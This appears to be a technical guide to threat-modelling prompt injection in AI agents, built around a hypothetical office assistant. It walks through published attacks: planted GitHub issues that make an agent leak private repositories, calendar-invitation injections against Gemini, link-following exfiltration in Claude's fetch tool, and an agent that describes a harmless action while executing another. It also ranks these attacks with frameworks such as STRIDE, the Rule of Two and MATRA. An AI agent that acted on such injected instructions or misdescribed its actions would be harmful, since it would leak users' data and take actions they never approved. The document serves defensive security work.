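The note should record what the user sees when approving an action. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that in coding agents the agent itself writes the summary that the user approves, so an attacker who controls the agent can make it describe a harmless action while it carries out a different one. Ordinary code can avoid this by building the approval prompt from the actual tool request. OpenAI has a similar safeguard in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, which can show the user the information that is about to be sent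 out. In the earlier example of the false compliance address, an employee who saw "Send the summary to the account owner?" would probably have agreed. The full email address would at least have given them a chance to notice the problem.

People also approve things out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people were careless. But in a test reported by Hyrax, human reviewers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

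The test involved programming commands, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product, so the percentages may not apply to an office worker approving a calendar invitation. The decline over a session is still a reason to measure how many prompts an employee sees in a normal day. Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts. This is plausible, but people may also reject a safe plan because they would do the work differently.

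Some actions never trigger a confirmation prompt. OpenAI exempts web addresses that its crawler has already found, because constant warnings would teach people to click through them. The office assistant's vendor might require confirmation for mail to an outside address but not for invitations. An attacker would then put the same text in an invitation. The tester should try every action with both a colleague and an outsider as the recipient, and note which attempts trigger a confirmation prompt.

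These rules also change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default in which the user approved every command and file change. In August 2026, the company switched the default on several plans to auto mode, which makes most of those decisions for the user. A threat model from July that relied on human approval would have been wrong by September for anyone using the default, so the note needs a date and a record of who or what gives approval.

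### Memory and scheduled tasks

An effect persists if it can influence the agent after the conversation that caused it has ended. The clearest example is an agent's saved memory, where Schneider warns that false entries survive from one session to the next. Suppose the office assistant had a memory, and an email led it to save a note that invoices should also go to an outside address. Even if the employee deleted the email the same day, the assistant might still act on the note a month later.

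Anything the agent writes and later reads is both a sink and a delivery channel. Lynch and Harang's diagram lists conversation history and memory as both inputs and outputs. The modeller should add a channel for each such store, even if no outsider can write to it directly. It is also easy to lose track of where stored text came from, so an instruction that may look suspicious in a stranger's email looks like something the employee once said when it appears in the assistant's memory.

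The office assistant has no memory feature, but it can update customer records that it will later read again. To test for persistence, the tester plants a harmless instruction, ends the conversation, deletes the item that contained the instruction and makes a related request in a new conversation. The tester must clear the test account afterwards, or the planted text may affect later tests.

A scheduled task is a request that the agent saves and carries out later, perhaps every week. It needs checking when someone creates it and again each time it runs, because the two checks catch different attacks.

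Suppose an email gets the assistant to create a task that sends new enquiries to an outside address every Monday. When the task runs, the assistant receives it as a standing request from the employee, and the email may no longer be in its input. A check at that point could pass because the assistant is doing exactly what the request says. The best chance to catch the attack is when the task is created, because the software can still trace it to the email and ask the employee about it.

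In the opposite case, the employee creates a legitimate task to summarise new enquiries every Monday and send the summary to the sales team. A check at creation finds nothing wrong. On Sunday an attacker submits an enquiry with hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it the next morning. The employee's permissions or the sales team's membership may also have changed since the task was created. Only a check when the task runs can account for these events.

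Confirmation prompts work badly for scheduled tasks because the employee may not be there to answer them. The tester should find out whether the product then waits for an answer, cancels the action, or treats the approval given when the task was created as open-ended permission for everything the task does later.

### Harmful answers without a tool call

An agent can also do harm just by writing text that the user acts on. Lynch and Harang outline an attack on Microsoft Copilot in which a planted email takes effect when an employee asks about payroll. Copilot asks the employee to enter a username and password to confirm their identity, then replies with a link to a site that imitates the company's payroll page. If the employee clicks the link, it sends the password to the attacker.

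A link like this belongs in the threat model as a disclosure sink that works only if someone clicks it. Lynch and Harang recommend removing all links the model writes and showing only links from fixed sources. This would stop the attack but make the office assistant less useful, because employees often want the link a customer sent. A compromise is to show each link's full destination and the item the link came from.

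False advice is harder to classify. An email might lead the assistant to tell an employee that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the employee might then send a payment to the attacker. The assistant has disclosed no data and changed nothing, so a vendor might reject the report, arguing that any summary can repeat a false statement.

How the assistant presents the claim can help decide such cases. If it only reports that an email from this sender gives new bank details, the case is like the earlier false delivery date, and the employee can judge the source. If it states as a fact that the details have changed, or leaves out a warning from the bank because the email asked it to, the attacker has influenced the answer. The modeller should record such an answer as a sink whenever an employee would probably act on it without checking. For a payment, the effective defence is outside the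 agent, and the company can require staff to confirm new bank details by telephone.

### The office assistant's sinks

The first four of the office assistant's actions can disclose data to an outsider. The fifth mainly alters data.

| Action | How data could leave | What else could go wrong | What to check about approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail | In the text or an attachment | A false message in the employee's name | Does the prompt show every recipient's address and the full text? |
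| Invite someone to an event | In the title or description | A phishing link that appears to come from a colleague | Does the invitation go out without a prompt? |
| Share a file | Through access to the file | Access that continues until someone removes it | Does the prompt name the person, or only the file? |
| Fetch a web address | In the address itself | Further untrusted text in the assistant's input | Can the assistant fetch an address that it has composed itself? |
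| Update a customer record | Only indirectly, if an outsider can see the record or another system acts on it | Wrong details, or text that influences the assistant later | Does the prompt show the old and new values? |

Fetching a web address is the entry a vendor is most likely to describe as read-only, so it needs a second look. The customer record does too, because if the company automatically sends statements to the email address in the record, an attacker who changes that address will receive the next one. The assistant itself will have disclosed nothing, so the tester has to ask which other systems use the record.

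The chat window gets a sixth row if the image test shows that it loads pictures from outside servers. The tester should repeat that test wherever employees can use the assistant, including the mobile app and any messaging service the company has connected.

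## Tracing attack paths across integrations

Four of the office assistant's five integrations are delivery channels, data stores and sinks at once. Email, for example, brings in strangers' text, holds private data and can carry that data out. An attacker can also combine integrations, using one to deliver text, a second as the source of data and a third to send the data out. Suppose a stranger fills in the enquiry form on the company's website, and the text goes into the customer database. An employee then asks the assistant to prepare for a call with the new customer. The text leads the assistant to search the mailbox for prices offered to other customers, copy them into the description of a calendar invitation and send it to the stranger.

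A team that reviewed these integrations one at a time might approve all three, because the form is meant to accept text from strangers, the employee is entitled to read the mailbox, and the calendar is meant for inviting people. The modeller therefore has to examine the whole attack path, from the channel, through the agent and the data it reaches, to the sink. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* calls such a path a "toxic flow" and notes that none of its steps needs to be malicious.

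### STRIDE, one component at a time

Many security teams already use STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six types of threat. The modeller usually checks each part of the data-flow diagram for each type of threat.

| Threat type | What goes wrong | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be another person or system | A stranger sends mail in a supplier's name |
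| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | A website visitor alters another customer's record |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because no reliable record exists | The log does not show whether the employee or the assistant sent a message |
| Information disclosure | Private data reaches the wrong person | An invitation contains another customer's prices |
| Denial of service | The product stops working for its users | Thousands of long emails use up the assistant's processing allowance |
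| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | A salesperson reads other regions' records through a shared login |

Christian Schneider, a security consultant, argues that an unsafe agent can pass this procedure. In his example, a team reviews an assistant much like Microsoft 365 Copilot. Access to the mailbox requires a login and has a limited scope. The search step filters what it retrieves, only authorised people can change the model's instructions, and the connectors check permissions against an approved list. Every part passes the review, but an attack like EchoLeak could still steal data.

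He gives three reasons. STRIDE has no category for an attacker's text that stays in the agent's input and affects its later reasoning. It treats the entry of hostile text and the leak of data as separate threats, although the first causes the second. It is also poorly suited to attacks in which every step is a permitted use of the product.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) also finds that STRIDE and two other established frameworks cannot trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE's six threat types. Both papers promote an alternative, so the researchers have a reason to stress STRIDE's shortcomings.

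Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw that Ayush Paul found in Claude's web-fetching tool. This flaw fits Schneider's argument better than EchoLeak does, because a thorough review of Copilot's link filter could have found the gap that EchoLeak used. Claude's tool refused addresses that the model had made up but would follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the agent spelled out the user's name by following one link after another. Every request went to a link that was on the page, so a check on individual requests would have allowed each one. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it has fetched.

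### The GitHub case

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a May 2025 attack that shows the same problem on a larger scale. A user has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user owns several private repositories and a public one, where anyone can report a problem by filing an issue. The attacker files an issue containing hidden instructions, and the user asks the agent to look at the public repository's open issues.

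The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. In the demonstration, the pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

| Step | Reviewed on its own | Reviewed as part of the path |
|---|---|---|
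| A stranger files an issue | GitHub lets anyone do this on a public repository | Untrusted content enters |
| The agent reads the issue | The user asked for it | Spoofing: the model treats the stranger's text as a request from the user |
| The agent reads private repositories | The user's account has access | Elevation of privilege: the stranger's text uses the user's rights |
| The agent opens a public pull request | The user may do this | Information disclosure: private data becomes public |

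The last column contains Schneider's own answer to his criticism, which is that STRIDE flags the attack when a team applies it to the path rather than to each component. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) builds this into a procedure. The modeller maps the data flows, marks the boundaries where a model's behaviour is probabilistic, applies an adapted checklist at each boundary and then draws the possible attacks. A team that knows STRIDE can therefore keep using it, but someone has to find the path first, and the checklist gives little help with that.

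Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. The only failure was that the model acted on the issue, and no vendor can yet guarantee that a model will never do this. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool request by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

A commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* objected that the user had given the agent too much access. GitHub can issue a token that works for a single repository, and with such a token the agent could not have read the private ones. The commenter is right, and a single-repository token is the simplest way to close this attack path. Invariant Labs had already argued that fixed permissions limit what an agent can do, and proposed a rule in the agent's software that allows only one repository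 per session. Its sample rule would have blocked the leak, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two public repositories. The rule also covers only GitHub, so an agent with a mail connector could still email a private repository's contents.

### Five zones

Schneider's method for finding attack paths divides an agent into five zones. The modeller starts at an entry point and follows the attacker's text through the zones. The last column of the table shows this path for the enquiry form.

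| Zone | What it covers | The enquiry-form path |
|---|---|---|
| Input surfaces | Everything that enters the agent's input | The assistant reads the enquiry in the customer's record |
| Planning and reasoning | How the agent interprets its goal and chooses tools | It decides that preparing for the call includes looking up other customers' prices |
| Tool execution | The operations that the agent's software runs | It searches the mailbox and sends an invitation to the stranger |
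| Memory and state | The conversation, intermediate results and saved memory | The prices stay in the conversation and are available to later requests |
| Communication between agents | Messages that one agent sends to another | None, because the office assistant is a single agent |

At each step, the modeller asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what happens if that control fails. In the planning zone, the vendor's software could compare the assistant's plan with the employee's request. That control might well fail, because looking up prices is a reasonable way to prepare for a sales call. In the tool zone, the software could ask the employee to approve before it invites an outsider. This control works only if the prompt shows the guest's address and the description. Schneider advises teams to finish tracing the path before they propose any controls.

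The fifth zone matters in products where several agents divide up the work. In one of his scenarios, a customer's message containing hidden instructions reaches an agent that sorts requests. That agent forwards the instructions to one that looks up information, which forwards them to one that can change accounts. Each agent does its usual job, so someone monitoring only one of them would notice nothing odd. An investigator would have to compare the whole sequence with what the customer asked for.

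Schneider then draws the most serious paths as attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps needed to reach it below. Each tree shows which steps are all required and which are alternatives. In the enquiry-form path, the stranger's text has to reach the assistant and influence it, and the assistant has to be able to read the mailbox. Blocking any one of these stops the attack on this path. For the last step, the attacker could use either an invitation or an email, so blocking only invitations would achieve little. Schneider wants at least two independent controls on every high-priority step. His method comes from consulting work, and he doesn't report how many more paths it finds than an ordinary review.

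### The lethal trifecta

Tracing every path takes time, so security teams often start with a rule of thumb. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that data theft is easy when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

Willison's warning was mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers. Vendors had fixed most of the earlier attacks he lists, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but no vendor can do that for a combination of tools that a user assembles. A tool that is safe in one person's agent may supply the missing third element in another's. All three elements can also come from a single integration, as in Willison's example of the GitHub server, which reads strangers' issues, opens private repositories and creates public pull requests. A modeller who looked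 only for paths between different services would have missed that attack path.

The trifecta covers the GitHub attack, ForcedLeak and the enquiry-form path. It applies only to data theft, so it does not cover destructive changes such as the overwritten delivery address. Willison acknowledged this limit in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), adding that other attacks on agents can be worse.

Asana, which makes work-management software, has amended the third element for this reason. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (Prusty, 2026) replaces external communication with the ability to create side effects. One example is an instruction that quietly retitles every project in a workspace. The change makes the rule more complete, but nearly every agent that does more than answer questions will then have the third element. Asana's agents can propose deletions and permission changes, but a person must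 always approve them.

Even in its original form, the trifecta does little to distinguish one connected product from another. The office assistant meets all three conditions through its mailbox alone. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar says this results from making agents useful, not from misconfiguration, because people want agents that read their data, understand outside material and act on it. It is more useful for a tester to ask which element the vendor could remove. Willison thinks it is usually the outward path. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, removes much of that path by limiting ChatGPT's outbound requests. OpenAI says injected instructions can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers.

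### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Its model was Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which warns browser developers against combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same code. Meta's rule says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
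- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in a single session must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates the choices with a hypothetical email agent. Without A, the agent reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real data, so a successful attack has no meaningful effect. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The office assistant's vendor would probably have to restrict C, since staff want the assistant to read customers' mail and have access to a real mailbox. Removing A by trusting known senders would leave the assistant open to attack from a supplier's compromised account.

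An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access but no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The order matters because anything the agent read online is still in its input.

Including "change state" lets the rule cover most of the attacks that the trifecta misses. It covers the overwritten delivery address, provided the modeller treats the customer database as a sensitive system. It still doesn't cover false statements in an answer, as Meta acknowledges.

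Willison at first praised the rule for filling the gap in his own. In an online discussion also headed *New prompt injection papers*, he then described a weakness. Meta's diagram had marked the combination of A and C as "safe", but an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that B covers every system that matters for security. On that reading, an agent with only A and C can change nothing important. The rule then depends heavily on which systems the modeller considers sensitive. A company might not consider its public social media account sensitive, for example, even though an agent could do harm by posting something offensive there.

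Others in the discussion doubted that the rule would work in practice. One argued that most useful agents need all three properties, so a person would have to approve so many actions that they would stop reading the requests. Another feared that managers would take "safe" literally and skip the rest of the security review. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to other security principles, and a threat model should use it the same way. The rule shows where a product needs a control, but not whether the control works.

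The rule also covers only one session at a time. McKerchar distinguishes between injections that end with the session, injections that the agent saves to memory, and injections that spread through data shared by several agents. The office assistant's users share a customer database, so one employee's assistant could write an injected instruction into a record, and a colleague's assistant could read it a week later and carry it out with the colleague's authority.

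### The office assistant's matrix

Rules of thumb tell the modeller that dangerous combinations exist, and a matrix lists them. The office assistant has five channels, four private stores and five sinks:

5 × 4 × 5 = 100 combinations

Four of the sinks can disclose data to an outsider, so 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations could end in theft. The other 20 end in a changed customer record.

The list grows quickly with each new integration. A messaging app that can receive messages from strangers, holds private conversations and can send messages would add one to each number, increasing the total from 100 to 180 (6 × 5 × 6). If the image test shows that the chat window is a sink, that alone would add 20 to the original 100.

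Software can help with larger products. Invariant Labs (2025) argues that an agent may use any combination of its tools, so an analyst has to consider every possible set. If reading and acting count as separate tools, the office assistant has nine tools and 2^9 = 512 possible sets, including the empty one. Invariant Labs' method, toxic flow analysis, labels each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then scores the sequences of tool requests that would cause harm. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls the method a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths. Invariant Labs' announcement gives no figures for missed paths or false alarms, and the results depend on the accuracy of the labels. A scanner that labelled the web page reader "read-only" would miss 20 of the office assistant's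 combinations.

Most of the 100 combinations do not belong in the first round of tests. The modeller can prune the list by asking who can write to each channel, what a single session can combine and which actions need approval. The figures below depend on settings invented for this example, and a tester would have to confirm the equivalent settings in a real product.

| Step | Disclosure combinations left | Record changes left |
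|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 80 | 20 |
| Merge record changes that differ only in the store | 80 | 5 |
| Set aside the channel that only staff can write to | 64 | 4 |
| Give web pages a separate kind of conversation | 36 | 3 |
| Remove file sharing for data that is not in a file | 27 | 3 |
| Set aside actions that need approval | 12 | 3 |

An attacker who wants to change a delivery address supplies the new address, so it doesn't matter which private store the assistant can also read. The modeller can therefore merge the 20 record changes into five, one for each channel. Attacks such as a false message in the employee's name also need a channel and a sink but no private data, so the modeller should list them separately.

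If the tester finds that the company has blocked outside files from the shared drive, only staff can write to it, and a test that imitates an anonymous outsider can skip the paths that start there. Those paths stay in the threat model for a later test that covers attacks by colleagues. The drive also stays on the list as a store, because an email could still make the assistant share a file from it.

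Suppose the vendor limits what one session can combine by letting the assistant read web pages only in a separate kind of conversation, with no access to the four stores or to earlier messages. Ordinary conversations then no longer have the page reader as a channel or a sink, which removes 28 disclosure combinations. However, the assistant can no longer open a link in a customer's email, and an employee could undo the separation by pasting a web summary into an ordinary conversation.

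The tools' limits rule out nine more combinations. The assistant can share existing files but can't create new ones, so it can't put a customer record into a file and share it. If the sharing tool lets the assistant add a message to the recipient, all nine become possible again, because the message can contain the data.

**Which actions need approval.** Suppose the vendor requires the employee's approval before the assistant sends mail or shares a file outside the company, but not before it sends an invitation or updates a record. Fifteen disclosure combinations then require approval. They should go on a second list rather than be dropped, because people approve things they should refuse. Most participants in Anthropic's study of permission prompts did so, even though they knew they were being evaluated.

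An approval rule can also miss a path if it defines "outside" too narrowly. According to Willison, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside servers, so opening a message could send the attacker a link that downloaded the user's files. For the office assistant, the tester should check whether the company's mail program loads such images. If it does, mail to the employee belongs on the first list too.

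The 12 remaining disclosure combinations all end in a calendar invitation. They start from the mailbox, the calendar or the customer database and can take data from any of the four stores. A confirmation prompt before the assistant invites an outsider would move all 12 to the second list, and the vendor could add one before testing begins. The three record changes would remain.

Finally, the modeller should join combinations that form a longer path. A record change puts text into the customer database, which is also a channel, so each of the three record changes could lead to any of the four disclosures that start there, giving 12 two-stage paths. Website visitors can already write to the database through the form, so a two-stage path is worth a separate entry only if it gives the attacker something more, such as the ability to write in a field that normally contains staff notes.

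The modeller should record which setting led them to remove or set aside each combination, and the date someone checked that setting. If the company allowed outside files on the shared drive again, four disclosures and one record change would return to the first list, and five more disclosures would join the second.

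## Ranking attack paths before testing

The pruned matrix left 15 combinations on the office assistant's first list: 12 that leak data through a calendar invitation and three that change a customer record. To decide which to test first, security teams usually rate each path for likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that someone attempts the attack and succeeds, or that a failure happens by accident. Impact is how much harm would follow.

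This way of ranking is much older than AI agents. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a standard reference, lists the elements of an assessment as threats, vulnerabilities, impact, and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. The ratings for likelihood and impact should stay separate because a control may change only one of them. For example, a confirmation prompt affects only likelihood, while limiting the assistant to recent mail reduces the impact of a leak. Risk analysts call the risk that remains after such controls residual risk.

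### Attack trees

The attack trees described earlier can also hold values for comparing attacks. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Opening the safe is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Overhearing the combination is an AND node because the attacker must both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

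The analyst assigns values only to the lowest steps in the tree and uses simple rules to calculate the rest. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest alternative, and an AND node costs the sum of its steps. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. A higher salary for that person might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the attacker would then turn to threats, which cost $60,000, so the cost of the attack would rise by only $40,000.

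The values also depend on the attacker. A graduate student probably won't bribe anyone, so an analyst worried only about students can ignore the bribery branch, but one worried about organised crime has to consider it.

Attack trees shorten the office assistant's list. The 12 disclosures need only four trees, one for each private store, because they all use the same three channels and end in a calendar invitation. The three record changes fit in a fifth tree.

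### MATRA

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., May 2026) turns attack trees into a rating method for agents and adapts NIST's approach.

After drawing the data-flow diagram and listing the assets that need protecting, the analyst first asks the people responsible for the business to rate, as Low, Moderate or High, how bad it would be if a given attacker, or an accident, compromised each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. High means major disruption or losses and a slow or even impossible recovery. The analyst then derives impact scenarios from these ratings. Each scenario names an asset and a specific harm, such as the theft of customers' personal details from the database.

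Each impact scenario becomes the top of a tree. The second level lists the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. The third level lists techniques, such as indirect prompt injection. The bottom level lists vectors, which apply a technique to a particular part of the product, for example by placing an indirect prompt injection in a support email.

The analyst rates each vector by combining two judgements, capability fit and residual success likelihood. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. It is High if the attacker has enough skill, Moderate if the attacker is one grade short, and Low if the attacker is two grades short. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite existing controls.

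| Capability fit | Residual likelihood Low | Residual likelihood Moderate | Residual likelihood High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An attacker will pick the easiest way to achieve each objective, so the analyst takes the highest vector likelihood within it. The attack fails if any objective fails, so the likelihood of the whole scenario is the lowest of these results. Low, Moderate and High count as 1, 2 and 3:

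risk = lowest objective likelihood × impact

A risk of 9 is Very High, 6 is High, 3 or 4 is Moderate, 2 is Low and 1 is Very Low.

### Customer data in OpenClaw

The case study uses OpenClaw, the open-source agent that could leak data through Telegram's link previews. Van hamme and colleagues imagine a developer who runs an online booking service alone. The developer instructs the agent through Telegram and lets it answer support email, run commands and query the live customer database. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about this invented deployment, and they report no attacks on it. They rated the impact of eight of the nine scenarios as High, so the ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood.

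In one scenario, a dishonest customer with little technical skill wants other customers' details and hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The customer has two objectives, to redirect the agent and to get the data out.

| Configuration | Redirect the agent | Get the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | 9 |
| Commands run in a sandbox without a network | High | High | 9 |
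| The same, with restricted mail recipients and cleaned links | High | Low | 3 |

By default, the agent can use a command-line program to send the records to an outside server. A sandbox, a closed-off environment for running commands, stops this if it has no network connection. The risk stays at 9 because the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email the records or put them in the address of an image that Telegram loads automatically. The risk falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts who the agent can email and removes or rewrites links in its replies that carry encoded data. The rating for redirecting the agent stays High throughout because reading customers' email is part of the agent's job.

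Before relying on the final score, a tester should check whether OpenClaw's browser is still a way out. The browser also runs outside the sandbox, and neither of the added controls limits which addresses it opens.

The score also depends on whether the attacker has the skill the attack needs. In the combination table, a vector with a Low residual likelihood is rated Low if the attacker lacks some of that skill and Moderate if the attacker has enough, in which case the scenario scores 6 instead of 3. Van hamme and colleagues write that this customer needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message, which supports the higher score.

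### Failures that need no attacker

MATRA also covers accidents, where skill doesn't matter. The analyst estimates how likely the failure is to happen by itself, and the vector's likelihood can't exceed that estimate.

In the paper's example, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the booking is unpaid. The command cancels paid bookings too, customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund completed transactions.

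Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of such a mistake Moderate and the likelihood that the database carries it out High. The lower rating, Moderate, combined with High impact gives a risk of 6. A read-only database login reduces the second likelihood to Low and the risk to 3, but it also prevents the agent from carrying out the legitimate request. The paper also suggests holding each change until a person confirms it, which would keep the feature, although the person has to notice the missing condition.

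The starting score of 6 is partly due to the method's convention of using the higher impact rating for both deliberate and accidental corruption of the database. In the paper's ratings, deliberate corruption is High and accidental corruption is Moderate. If the accident had been scored as Moderate, the read-only login would have reduced its risk from 4 to 2. The control helps under either rating, but the accident would rank lower among the scenarios if scored as Moderate.

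The same database needs a different control against overload. In another scenario, a competitor plants text on a web page that makes the agent run an enormous query, which takes the booking service down. Limiting the time and resources each query can use reduces the risk score from 9 to 3. A read-only login would not help, because the query only reads data.

A modeller who starts every path at a delivery channel will miss accidents, which don't have one. For example, the office assistant might confuse two customers with similar names and change the wrong record after an innocent request. A filter for hostile text can't prevent that, but showing the employee the customer's name with the old and new values could help against both accidents and attacks.

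### The Gemini calendar invitations

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair first used their own accounts to attack Google's Gemini web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, then rated the harm to a private user.

In most of the attacks, the instructions were in the title of a calendar invitation, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. Many told Gemini to wait until the user typed something ordinary, such as "thanks". The delay helped the attack get past a safeguard. Gemini has separate agents for the calendar, home devices and other services, and only a central model can start them. The calendar agent passed the planted title to the central model as part of its answer. When the user next replied, the central model started another agent.

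The study sorts 14 scenarios into five classes:

| Class | What happens | Scenarios and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The text changes the current conversation | Phishing (Very High), offensive messages (High), spam (Medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters saved memory | Disinformation (Low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (Medium) |
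| Automatic agent invocation | A different Gemini agent acts | Opening windows (Critical), turning on a boiler (High), switching lights (High) |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on an Android phone | Video streaming, email theft and a worm (all Critical), theft of meeting details (Very High), finding the user's location (High), downloading a file (Medium) |

Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 11 of these. On the study's website, they credit the memory attack to earlier work by Johann Rehberger. The phishing and worm scenarios extend attacks that worked. A link in a reply could lead to a fake login page, and stolen email contacts could receive the same planted message.

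Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They grade impact from negligible to critical on financial, operational, safety and privacy scales, and take the highest of the four grades. A loss of more than $10,000 is critical. An attack that opens a window is severe for safety but critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the user at home.

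Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The middle column follows the paper's description of a typical attack, and the last column gives the paper's estimate for an attack on a better-defended assistant.

| Factor | Gemini as attacked | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI expert) |
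| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (details of the defences) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Average | 2.5 (very likely) | 1.17 (unlikely) |

A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into the risk rating. The paper reports that 73% of the threats are High or worse, but its list of ratings gives 10 of 14, or 71%. Among the 11 demonstrated scenarios, 8 are High or worse (73%). Neither figure measures how often Gemini users face serious attacks, because the researchers chose the scenarios. Counting the boiler and the lights as one attack, for example, would have changed the percentage.

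### The lower ratings and Google's fixes

In the last column, Nassi and colleagues estimate the effect of five defences they propose themselves. These include asking for confirmation before Gemini acts on outside data and comparing what Gemini does with and without that data. They predict that the six most serious threats would fall to Medium and the other eight to Low or Very Low.

Google's own fixes partly overlap with these proposals. After the researchers reported the attacks in February 2025, Google added more confirmation prompts, stricter checks on links and a classifier for hostile instructions. According to the statement on the Nassi and colleagues website, which gives no success rates, Google reran the original attacks and many variations. The lower ratings are therefore predictions for the proposed defences, and nobody measured them on Google's updated product.

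The estimated average of 1.17 is also just below 1.2, the threshold for moderately likely. If an attacker could prepare in less than a month instead of several months, the average would rise to 1.33, and the risk of email theft or video streaming would be High instead of Medium.

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack on Gemini through calendar invitations, the private-meetings case mentioned earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes carefully worded natural language in an invitation's description field. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* calls the text simple and reports that the attack put summaries of the victim's private meetings in a new calendar event. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the attack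 got past the changes Google had made after the earlier study. Google has since blocked the attack.

A simple text is hard to reconcile with a prediction that attackers would need a cluster of processors and detailed knowledge of the defences. However, Google may not have adopted all five proposals, so Miggo's result is stronger evidence about Google's defences at the time than about the proposed ones.

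### Choosing between the schemes

MATRA suits a team that works with the company using the agent, because it needs architecture documents, a list of controls and someone who can judge the harm to the business. An outside researcher with a user account rarely has these. The Gemini study's scales are easier for that researcher to use, since most of the six factors describe the attack itself. However, the impact scales would need changing for the office assistant. A $10,000 loss is critical for a private user but may be minor for a company, and the study has no scale for harm to a company's customers.

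The schemes also differ in how much a single obstacle lowers an attack's likelihood. An attack that needs the assistant's secret source code but is otherwise as easy as possible scores 0 for knowledge and 3 for the other five factors. Its average is 2.5, which counts as very likely on the Gemini study's scale. In MATRA, an objective that the attacker can't achieve keeps the whole scenario's likelihood low. MATRA is therefore the safer choice for paths with several necessary steps.

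A demonstrated attack is better evidence of likelihood than an analyst's guess. But researchers can demonstrate only the attacks they think of, and a demonstration can't show what a particular company would lose. Threat modelling and demonstrations work well together if the modeller gets impact ratings from the company and checks likelihood ratings against demonstrations on the same product.

### Objections to the ratings

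Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihoods come from expert judgement and that a tree can contain only attacks that the analyst knows or that published catalogues list. They reply that anyone can inspect each rating, that coarse grades limit the effect of opinion on the result, and that a newly discovered technique has an obvious place in the tree. The first reply is convincing, since a reader who disagrees with the 3 in the customer-data scenario can find the rating that produced it. Coarse grades are a weaker defence because, as that scenario showed, a change of one grade can double the score. Schneier suggests having another person extend the tree, which helps with missing attacks.

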